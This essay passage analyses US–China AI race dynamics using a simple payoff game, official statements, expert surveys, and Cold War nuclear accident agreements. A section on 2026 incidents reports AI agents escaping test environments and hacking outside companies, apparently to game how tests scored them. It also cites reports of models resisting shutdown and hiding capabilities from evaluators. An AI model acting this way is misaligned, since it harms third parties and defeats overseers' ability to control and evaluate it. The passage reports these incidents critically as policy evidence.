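A state that really does have much better safety methods could also lower the rival's 20 per cent by sharing some of them. If it refuses to share them to keep its lead, it is no longer racing only to prevent a disaster. Refusing may still be reasonable if it expects the rival to respond by building something more dangerous.

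### What players did in simulated races

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising simulates something no one has yet observed, a race between two great powers for superintelligence. Teams play the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all seeking AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent expert questioned the three main facilitators about the patterns they had seen.

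The companies usually ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Companies sided with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft was among the most common events, and teams stole either finished systems or the secrets behind them.

Players did agree to slow down and concentrate on safety, usually when governments imposed the agreements. But players still found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Good endings almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators came to think that a good ending often depended on an agreement that guaranteed each state's independence and values. Such a guarantee would make coming second less dangerous, and in the simple games, players need less trust to hold back when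 coming second is less dangerous.

The facilitators' report is weak evidence about how often real governments would race. The game's designers made it resemble a race and meant it to teach players about catastrophic risks. Players also know that nobody will die if they gamble. The report is better evidence of how agreements might fail, because players found their own ways to deceive each other without the designers telling them to.

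### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States that can't trust each other might rely on threats instead. Fudenberg and Koh mention *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, as one outline of this approach. The United States and China would each hold back because the other could sabotage or destroy its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

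The threat of sabotage doesn't require either state to believe the other's promises. In the invented game above, when each state would lose 20 in a disaster, a state that builds alone gains 2. If its rival can wreck the project before it is finished, the builder instead loses 2. Building is then no longer worthwhile if the sabotage is more than 50 per cent likely to succeed. Sabotage could therefore produce restraint where the shared danger is too small to do so by itself.

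The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. In the same game, it loses 12 if it holds back while the other state builds. Sabotage with an even chance of success reduces that loss by 6 on average, so the rival will act only if it expects to lose less than 6 from retaliation. A cyberattack that ruins a training run might meet that condition. A missile strike on a data centre in California or Inner Mongolia almost certainly would not, unless the attacker thought it was about to lose everything.

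The main weakness of the scheme is that nobody can say clearly what would trigger an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a data centre that trains a dangerous system looks much like one that runs a search engine. A state may start a war needlessly if it attacks too early, or act too late if it waits for proof. To decide when to attack, it needs much the same information as a treaty would require, but has no inspectors to collect it. Each side would also have reason to hide its projects, bury them or spread them over many sites, which would make later decisions harder. During a crisis, an ordinary equipment failure might look like the start of an attack.

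Threats of sabotage and agreements on AI could support each other. If two governments had agreed which projects were too dangerous to build, each would know what the other might attack, and inspections would make a false alarm less likely. Without such an agreement, a government that saw no great danger in its own project would probably treat sabotage of it as an ordinary act of war.

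## Whether governments believe the danger is shared

Governments act on the danger they perceive, which may be far from the real one. If a frontier AI project had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster but the ministers in charge thought the chance was 2 per cent, they would act on the 2 per cent. Roussel and colleagues say that the choice depends on perceived danger, but they leave differences in belief between governments to later work.

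### Two governments with different estimates

In the invented game from earlier, two governments might agree that each would lose 100 (L) in a disaster but disagree about q, the chance that a project causes one.

| | Payoff expected by a government that puts q at 0.1 | Payoff expected by a government that puts q at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | −6 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | −20 | −12 |
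| Both build | −21 | −6 |

The first government holds back and the second builds, whatever the rival does, so mutual restraint is impossible if they face each other. If the cautious government is right about q, the other gets −6 instead of the 2 it expected. It has then hurt itself too, even though it was neither reckless nor hostile given what it believed.

If L is 100, the expected loss outweighs the lead once a government estimates q at more than 4 per cent. Between 4 and about 9 per cent, the government will hold back only if it trusts its rival to do the same. Above about 9 per cent, it will hold back even without that trust.

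One doubting government does even more harm when the disaster is smaller. With L at 60, the government that believes in a 10 per cent risk is in a trust dilemma, so it joins a race it thinks is a terrible idea.

Two governments may race even if both believe in that 10 per cent risk. With L still at 60, a government that thinks there is only an even chance that its rival takes the danger seriously will build, and the rival will probably build in response. Each government therefore needs to know what the other believes, but it must rely mostly on what officials say.

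### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese policy documents have discussed loss of control over AI since 2024. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in a Hong Kong newspaper, compares the wording of two versions of an official AI safety framework. The 2024 version said that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

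Those words don't necessarily come from China's top leaders. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the 2025 framework as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. One of those experts, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the cyberspace regulator's website that the framework aims to protect humanity's long-term survival (China Daily, 2025).

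The standards committee TC260 drew up the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), under the regulator's guidance. It goes further than earlier versions. Its preface says AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun human foresight and control. The framework calls for research into common rules for catastrophic risks, and for timely action against threats to human survival.

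But the framework also makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. Its list of safety risks includes "certain countries", plainly meaning the United States, using export controls to cut off chips and software. A Chinese official who says that AI is dangerous may therefore be thinking partly of the risk that China won't have enough of it.

China's leaders speak more generally. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping asked a conference in Shanghai how people should get along with thinking machines and how to keep decisions secure when algorithms take part in them, according to the official *Full text* of Xi's speech (2026). He said that AI must always remain under human control, but he did not propose slowing its development. *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows* (ul Khaliq, 2026) reports that he also warned against "overstretching" national security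 in AI and called for open-source development and cooperation.

China's Foreign Ministry responded in September after Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). It is unclear whether he was dismissing the danger of AI. Amodei's essay had also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). By fear-mongering, Guo could have meant the warnings about AI, the warnings about China, or both.

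He said more the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he says that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from getting out of control, and that no country or company can find a solution alone. Together with the framework, which came out on the day of the first statement, this suggests that Beijing accepts that loss of control is possible but thinks regulation can prevent it. In terms of the game, Beijing seems to believe that L is large but that competent officials can keep q small. A government with those beliefs would readily agree to safety practices but see little reason to stop building AI.

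Some Chinese warnings concern a danger that isn't shared. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, The Standard reports. He was worried that someone could use such a model against China.

### What American officials have said

In a phone call to an industry event in September 2026, President Trump said that robots and AI would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He added that people who attacked AI were playing into the hands of others who didn't want it to succeed, possibly including China.

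Trump had softened by 8 November, when CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview in which he said "I don't mind guardrails" but refused to accept rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express article *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, though it was unclear how strong these would be.

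Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* recounts that the interviewer, Ross Douthat, mentioned to Trump that some heads of AI companies themselves see a 10 per cent chance that the technology will destroy humanity. Trump replied that China would have it anyway, that the risk was less real than people said, and that he thought the Justice Department could manage it. He said he had told the head of one large company to get ready to go to prison.

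His answer contains two beliefs, either of which could prevent restraint. He thinks the danger is small, so building looks worthwhile. He also expects China to build regardless of what the United States does, so holding back looks pointless unless the danger is great enough to justify doing so alone. Persuading him that the danger is real would change only the first belief.

The second belief rests partly on Trump's mistaken claim that China has no guardrails. The Standard describes Chinese rules of May 2026 that require developers to be able to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. His claim would have been closer to the truth if he had meant limits on how capable a system may become, since the Chinese government has spent 2026 promoting AI in every industry.

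Trump's view isn't the only one in American government. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a security policy centre in Geneva, notes that members of Congress from both parties have drafted rules for the most powerful systems. In June Trump himself ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release. The piece argues that governments now worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control, though it acknowledges that the last is the most disputed. The other three depend on how people choose to use AI, and a government may worry mostly about how others use it.

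Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm of losing control of AI is growing, and that this already drives policy. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the following month, and the safety institutes that followed. They also cite polls in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity and 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. The polls are good evidence of public opinion, but the official record is less encouraging because Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Official concern that rises under one president can disappear under the next, so Beijing has little reason to count on it.

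### What experts think

Experts disagree enough about AI's dangers that a government can find one to support its policy. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the largest survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023. Most thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but the median researcher still saw a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question mentioned humans being unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent.

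In the game with L at 100, a government that puts q at 5 per cent holds back only if it trusts its rival, while one that puts it at 10 per cent holds back regardless. The comparison with the survey is loose, because the survey asked about AI as a whole and q concerns a single project. But researchers' answers can differ by that much when the question changes slightly, and a government's decision may depend on the difference. Most of the people invited to take part in the survey didn't reply, and those who did were experts in building AI, not necessarily in predicting its effects on the world. Their answers also predate the systems that now worry governments.

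The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in February that current AI systems couldn't yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. It gives no single probability of a loss of control, and it found that experts disagreed widely about how likely one was. Some people inside AI companies are much more alarmed. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

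Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, is among the best-known sceptics. He argues that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world and can't plan as people do, so making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. His argument is a reason to doubt that superintelligence is near, but it is less reassuring about systems that are already very good at breaking into computers, since a program could do a lot of damage online without understanding the physical world.

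The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and careful with dangerous ones. They also think people can control powerful systems in familiar ways, by restricting what the systems can access, monitoring them and auditing the results, even if nobody can guarantee the systems have good aims. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, q is low for any developer that takes ordinary precautions, and governments should concentrate on making sure developers take them.

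Chinese and American experts seem to disagree with each other less than optimists and pessimists do within each country. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Their agreement could help negotiators, provided both governments listen to the same kind of expert.

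### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 an incident gave governments more concrete evidence than a survey. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose site hosts AI models for developers around the world. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test scored them.

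OpenAI wrote in its incident report that the attack took place from 11 to 13 July and that the company traced it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Hugging Face, an American company like OpenAI, analysed the intrusion with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because American models had tighter restrictions and proved less useful, according to The Standard.

Other developers had similar trouble. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Researchers told Reuters that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

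Official reactions differed as much as the earlier statements had. Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later, without naming any company, the new TC260 framework included a boxed passage on models that had broken into outside systems to improve their test scores, resisted shutdown, or hidden their capabilities from evaluators.

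Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Axios. That same month, Trump called fears of AI a hoax. California went furthest, and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November, after what it calls dozens of such incidents. Under these proposals, the state would require independent testing, could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors. They are not yet law, and Trump had already told the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

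The incidents were security failures, and a sceptic can reasonably argue that they were nothing more. The developers had built weak test environments and can build stronger ones, and nobody died. The agents could also be stopped, so this was not loss of control in the full sense. The developers needed the remedies that Narayanan and Kapoor propose.

On the other hand, the agents did things their developers hadn't intended, and the people harmed were outsiders who couldn't have prevented it by running their own laboratories more carefully. Several companies in two countries had similar problems, so one firm's carelessness can't explain them. The incidents are fairly strong evidence that capable agents will sometimes escape and that the builder may be slow to notice, but much weaker evidence about how much harm an escaped system could do. A government that already feared a catastrophe has reason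 to raise its estimate of q, while one that never believed L was large can treat the incidents as an expensive nuisance.

How far an incident should change a government's mind depends on how much more likely the incident would be if AI is hard to control than if it is easy. Suppose a government thinks q is 10 per cent if AI is hard to control and 1 per cent if it is easy, and sees one chance in nine that it is hard. Its overall estimate of q is then 2 per cent. If it considers an escape three times as likely when AI is hard to control, one incident raises the estimate to about 3.5 per cent and a second to nearly 6. With L at 100, the government stops wanting to build alone at 4 per cent, so two incidents are enough to change its decision. But if it thinks careless testing makes escapes almost as common when AI is easy to control, so that an escape is only 1.2 times as likely when AI is hard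 to control, reaching 4 per cent takes eight incidents. The calculation treats incidents as independent, which overstates the evidence when several laboratories test similar systems in similar ways.

This also explains how two governments can read the same incident report and come no closer to agreement. They may agree on every fact about what the agents did but disagree about whether better security would have been enough.

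### Telling fear from cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. A government can easily suspect that a rival's warnings about AI are cheap talk, because a state benefits from its rival's restraint even if there is no danger, and so would like its rival to be afraid even if it isn't afraid itself.

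Officials and state media in the United States and China have voiced suspicion that warnings about AI serve the other country. According to Business Standard, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Trump suggested that criticism of AI might serve China.

The suspicion has some basis. Amodei asked for both a global slowdown and chip restrictions that would slow China in particular, though someone who sincerely feared both uncontrolled AI and Chinese dominance would ask for the same things. Xi's proposals also suit China, since the new World AI Cooperation Organization has its headquarters in Shanghai and a narrower idea of national security would presumably mean fewer export controls. When a policy serves a government's interests, observers can infer very little from it about whether the government is sincere.

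A government's willingness to give up an advantage is better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe (q) at 2 per cent and the loss (L) at 100 gives up 2 by holding back if its rival does too, and about 6 if its rival builds. With the same L, a government that puts q at 10 per cent is better off holding back in both cases. So if a state could easily race but doesn't, its rival can infer that it probably fears a catastrophe.

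| What a government might do | If it fears a disaster from any project | If it only wants to slow its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Delay its own most capable systems | Willing, if it expects its rival to do so too | Unwilling, unless it is behind or can cheat |
| Admit foreign inspectors | Willing, if they can't steal much | Wants them only in the rival's laboratories |
| Report its own companies' accidents | Has a reason to warn others | Publicises only the rival's |
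| Share safety methods with its rival | Gains if the rival's project becomes safer | Gains little |

There is little evidence so far that governments believe the danger is shared. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules. The Standard takes this as a sign that Beijing can delay deployment when governance lags behind. The episode does show that Beijing has that power, but the rules were largely about what chatbots might say, including about politics, and had little to do with catastrophe. The American scheme for access before release is voluntary and delays release by at most a month.

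Spending suggests that governments do not believe the danger is shared. Roussel and colleagues mention that critics of a ban on superintelligence often cite Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to invest more than 53 billion dollars to build it. The Chinese government could presumably have discouraged that announcement if the idea terrified it. But it may equally think that superintelligence is too distant to worry about, or regard the word as advertising.

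A government that keeps building AI may still sincerely fear it, since it may be building only because it expects its rival to. Waiting for the other side to pause first is therefore a poor way to judge whether it is afraid. Opening a laboratory or admitting an accident requires giving up less than pausing does, so a frightened government can do it before it trusts anyone. China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside its AI companies, and Moonshot did not answer when Reuters asked about Kimi K3. Washington would learn more from a frank official account from Beijing of what happened in that test than from another speech about human control.

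## What the danger of nuclear accidents led rivals to agree

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, rivals for a quarter of a century, promised to tell each other immediately about certain accidents with their nuclear weapons. They already had a hotline, and they later added rules for their navies and a pair of offices for exchanging warnings. Neither gave up any weapons under the 1971 agreement, and both kept building more. At their largest, the two arsenals held more than 60,000 weapons, according to *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). Kissinger ran much of the American side of this diplomacy in the 1970s, and Allison is a political scientist at Harvard.

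In one kind of nuclear accident, a bomb goes off by mistake where its owner stores or carries it, which would mostly kill the owner's own people. In the other, a false alarm convinces a government that it is under attack, and the government may start a war that neither side wants. Only the second kind clearly gives a rival a reason to help prevent it.

### A bomb that falls on its owner

In early 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with the explosive power of millions of tons of TNT. Both had their arming switches set to "safe", but the breakup triggered mechanical steps that normally need a person, and both bombs began the sequence that leads to an explosion.

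The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) draws on a declassified report from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The first bomb landed almost intact but didn't explode because its switch was still on "safe". The second fell without a working parachute, so a timer never started the battery the bomb needed. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's electrical contacts, without which the bomb couldn't go off.

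Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. The public learned of his assessment only in 2013, after the author Eric Schlosser gave the document to The Guardian (Connecticut Public, 2013). The switch worked as its designers intended that time, but the same switch had failed in other incidents.

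In August 1958, about two and a half years before the crash, an officer briefing President Eisenhower told him that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". But in 1959 Sandia's own specialists wrote that weapons ready for immediate use could never be absolutely safe, and that safety was a matter of probability. They also worried that after an accident the public might demand a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". So one reason to make the bombs safer was to let the armed forces keep them on alert.

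The United States could make its own bombs safer without Soviet agreement, just as it could fix the Patriot's software. In the late 1960s it set a limit of one chance in a million per year of an accidental nuclear explosion, for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons, but found this hard to meet. In the mid-1970s Sandia identified four types of weapon that needed urgent review, and the same four still worried its specialists years later.

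Other accidents hurt people outside the country that owned the bombs. American weapons contaminated land at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968, though without a nuclear explosion. The United States had to clean up both sites and calm two allies. None of this gave the Soviet Union much reason to cooperate. But the 1959 study did mention one danger that Moscow would have shared, that someone might mistake an accident for the start of a nuclear war.

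### A war that starts by mistake

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Crews at American missile silos received a preliminary warning. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

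Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* blames the false alarm on a realistic training tape that someone put into the warning computer by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this version a distortion and says that software simulating an attack during a test somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

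Five days after the alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that there should be no errors in such matters. The Pentagon drafted most of the reply, which dismissed his message as "inaccurate and unacceptable". A senior State Department adviser thought this was gratuitously snotty, and the Soviet government said it was not satisfied.

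Under the 1971 agreement, each side had to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects in circumstances that could lead to war. Brezhnev complained only after American newspapers had reported the alarm, so Washington had probably not told him first. American officials could have argued that there were no objects to detect and that nobody had come close to firing. A promise to report accidents leaves much to the judgment of the government that had the accident.

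Further false alarms followed in May and June 1980, and investigators blamed the June ones on a 46-cent computer chip. During one of these alarms, it seems, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and told him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was about to phone the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. The archive's 2012 account puts it in November 1979, but that month's alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., so the June date fits much better.

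Carter's defence secretary told him to expect more false alarms and to trust the people who read the data. That trust was reasonable in quiet times. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the archive discusses, argues that the same errors could have ended much worse if relations had been tense or a Soviet missile test had coincided with them.

A calculation with invented numbers supports him. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm means there is about a 0.1 per cent chance that missiles are coming. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is one in 100, the same alarm means there is about a 91 per cent chance. If officers then check a separate system that misses one real attack in 100, and it shows nothing, the chance drops to about 9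 per cent.

A phone call to the other government would lower it much less. A government that was attacking would deny it, so the listener would learn almost nothing from a denial. Forden objects similarly to the joint US-Russian centre for sharing warning data that the Clinton administration promoted. He argues that Russia would never believe that the United States would pass on news of its own attack. In three of the four false alarms he describes, officers decided against responding because their satellites showed no attack.

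In the remaining case, in September 1983, new Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, did not pass the warning on, because he thought nobody would start a war with so few.

Advance notice can fail as well. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. A notification had gone out beforehand, but Russian radar operators thought the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, and President Yeltsin activated the device he would use to consult his commanders about a nuclear strike.

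### What Washington and Moscow agreed

The two governments had talked about these dangers for years before they agreed on anything. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, begins with a Soviet proposal of 1954 for safeguards against surprise attack. Experts met in Geneva in 1958 without conclusive results. In 1962 both governments included better communication between leaders in their proposals for general disarmament, but the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of its programme. A modest measure that both sides supported therefore depended on a disarmament treaty that neither expected soon.

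The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 pushed the United States and the Soviet Union toward agreement. In December the United States proposed measures that the two governments could adopt one at a time, including a direct communications link between their capitals. They signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963.

| Agreement | What prompted it | What each side promised |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | The Cuban missile crisis | To keep its end of the line working and deliver messages to its leader promptly |
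| Accidents agreement, September 1971 | Concern about accidental war during arms talks | To guard against accidental or unauthorised use, report dangerous incidents at once, and announce missile launches towards the other side |
| Incidents at sea agreement, May 1972 | Collisions and threatening manoeuvres | To avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations, and watch it from a safe distance |
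| Risk reduction centres, September 1987 | An American initiative backed by two senators | To exchange notices of missile tests and other activity through permanent offices |

The hotline connected teleprinters, not red telephones, through a cable that ran via London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. The two governments chose writing over speech to give leaders time for a careful translation and a considered answer. They used the line almost two dozen times during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. One American message explained why US warships were moving in the Mediterranean, which Moscow might have taken as a sign that they were about to join the war. Moscow could compare the explanation with what the ships did next, so it was more useful than a bare denial would be during a missile alarm.

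The accidents agreement requires very little. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), each side maintains and improves its safeguards "as it deems necessary", so neither can tell the other what to fix, and there are no inspections. If an accident might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war, the weapon's owner must report the accident and try to make the weapon harmless. In 1976 the two governments added a protocol on how to send these notifications, as the National Security Archive's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* records.

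At sea, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and aircraft of both navies made threatening passes. According to FAS, the United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says that naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions because they treated the negotiations as a practical matter and kept politics out of them.

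The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up risk reduction centres just under two years after the summit at which President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, asked experts to study them, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987). The centres handle routine notices, while the hotline is reserved for heads of government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*, the centres were expected to carry notice of missile tests, large bomber exercises and the dates of inspections under future treaties. Centres set up to prevent accidents could therefore also make it easier to check that each side was showing restraint.

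The two sides also discussed the safety of the weapons themselves. American engineers had invented permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a warhead from working without the right code. Kissinger and Allison say that each government wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists and rogue groups in the other's territory, who could threaten both. The two governments therefore told each other what methods they used. This closely resembles the exchange of safety techniques in the simple game above, because a lock on a Soviet warhead protected Americans without making the warhead any better at destroying an American city.

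A civilian accident led to a wider agreement. In 1986, the reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The effect on other countries did not depend on anyone mistaking the accident for an attack. States responded by agreeing on a convention for notifying each other of nuclear accidents, and those that wanted reactors kept them.

### The weapons they kept

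None of these agreements limits how many weapons a state may have. The most ambitious attempt at restraint came earlier, in 1946, when the United States proposed that an international authority own all atomic weapons. The Americans would hand over their bombs and share their secrets, and every state would promise not to build any. Bernard Baruch presented the plan at the United Nations, but the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

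The United States and the Soviet Union might both have been safer under the Baruch Plan than in the arms race that followed. But the Soviet Union would have had to stop working on a bomb and trust the only state that had one to give it up. In a trust dilemma, a state with so little confidence in its rival builds weapons of its own.

By 1962, American leaders knew the danger was enormous. Kissinger and Allison cite an intelligence estimate that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. The arms race continued without slowing sharply, and the United States built most of its long-range missiles in the next few years. Even the prospect of a huge shared disaster, then, does not always lead to restraint.

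Conitzer's example of the tenants helps explain this. Once each country could destroy the other, another thousand warheads hardly made a war worse, so a country that stopped building them while its rival continued would have fallen behind without becoming much safer.

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their strategic weapons through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In 1972 they agreed to limit increases in missile launchers and, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, to limit defences against missiles. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to reduce long-range forces under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START).

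Fear of accidents explains only a little of this. By the time Nixon became president in 1969, Kissinger later wrote, the United States had to rethink strategies it had formed when it was superior. Both sides had spent huge sums trying to get decisively ahead, and neither had managed it. In the game's terms, the gain from building had shrunk when the danger was already very large. An expensive stalemate is a fairly good reason to bargain even without the threat of annihilation, though Kissinger had good reason to present his diplomacy as a wise response to that threat.

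The ABM Treaty was also meant to give neither side a reason to strike first in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and can destroy 900 of the other's in a surprise attack. A defence that can stop 95 missiles is almost useless to the victim of such an attack, because 905 get through. But if the side with the defence attacks first, the other can fire back only 100 missiles, and 5 get through. If both sides had such a defence, each would have a reason to strike first and to fear that the other was about to.

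Limiting defences also makes accidental war less likely, because a leader who is confident of being able to retaliate later can wait when a warning looks doubtful. The accidents agreement came out of SALT. According to the State Department, the delegations found early on that they shared a concern about accidental war and set up a working group on it. Washington and Moscow signed the agreement eight months before the two treaties of 1972. In this case agreement on accidents depended on talks about restraint, whereas the two governments made progress on the hotline only after separating it from such talks.

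Even so, agreements to reduce risk generally came before agreements to limit weapons. The two governments set up the hotline 18 years after Hiroshima, first limited missile launchers after 27 years, and agreed to eliminate a class of nuclear missile only after 42. The risk-reduction measures also required less of them, so it isn't surprising that they were easier to agree on.

Risk-reduction measures have also lasted longer than limits on weapons. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the 2010 treaty that further reduced long-range forces, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The accidents agreement and the agreement on risk reduction centres have no expiry date. Neither government would gain much by leaving them, but either may want to leave a treaty that limits its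 weapons when its plans change.

The superpowers found it easier to agree on restraint for other countries. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 186 states have promised not to acquire nuclear arsenals, according to Kissinger and Allison. Both superpowers feared the spread of the bomb, and the treaty let them act against it while keeping their own weapons. Leading AI states might well agree on a similar arrangement, but it would be much less attractive to other states.

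Whether states accepted a nuclear agreement seems to have depended more on how much they had to give up than on whether its supporters appealed to their fear or their sympathy. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which supporters defended on humanitarian grounds, though several have signed agreements to prevent accidents. This is weak evidence that great powers respond to shared danger but not to humanitarian concern, because the treaty requires states to give up every weapon, while the accident agreements require them to send messages. The Baruch Plan would also have required states to give up the bomb entirely, and it failed even though its supporters appealed to states' fear for their own survival.

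Humanitarian feeling may have had more influence on the use of nuclear weapons. Eoin McNamara's *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats stigma as one of the useful things to borrow from nuclear history, because a taboo on nuclear weapons grew up around the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation could explain this restraint between nuclear powers, but it less easily explains why nuclear states have also held back against enemies without nuclear weapons.

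### How far the comparison with AI holds

McNamara, who works at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, defends the nuclear analogy in a limited form. He recommends starting with reciprocal risk reduction, based on the Cold War idea of graduated reciprocation, in which one side makes a small concession and makes more if the other responds in kind. Kissinger and Allison similarly argue that the United States and China can discover "islands of shared interests" because bitter rivals have done so before. In 2023, they thought that proposals to pause or abolish AI repeated nuclear-era ideas that had failed because they required leading states to give up some sovereignty.

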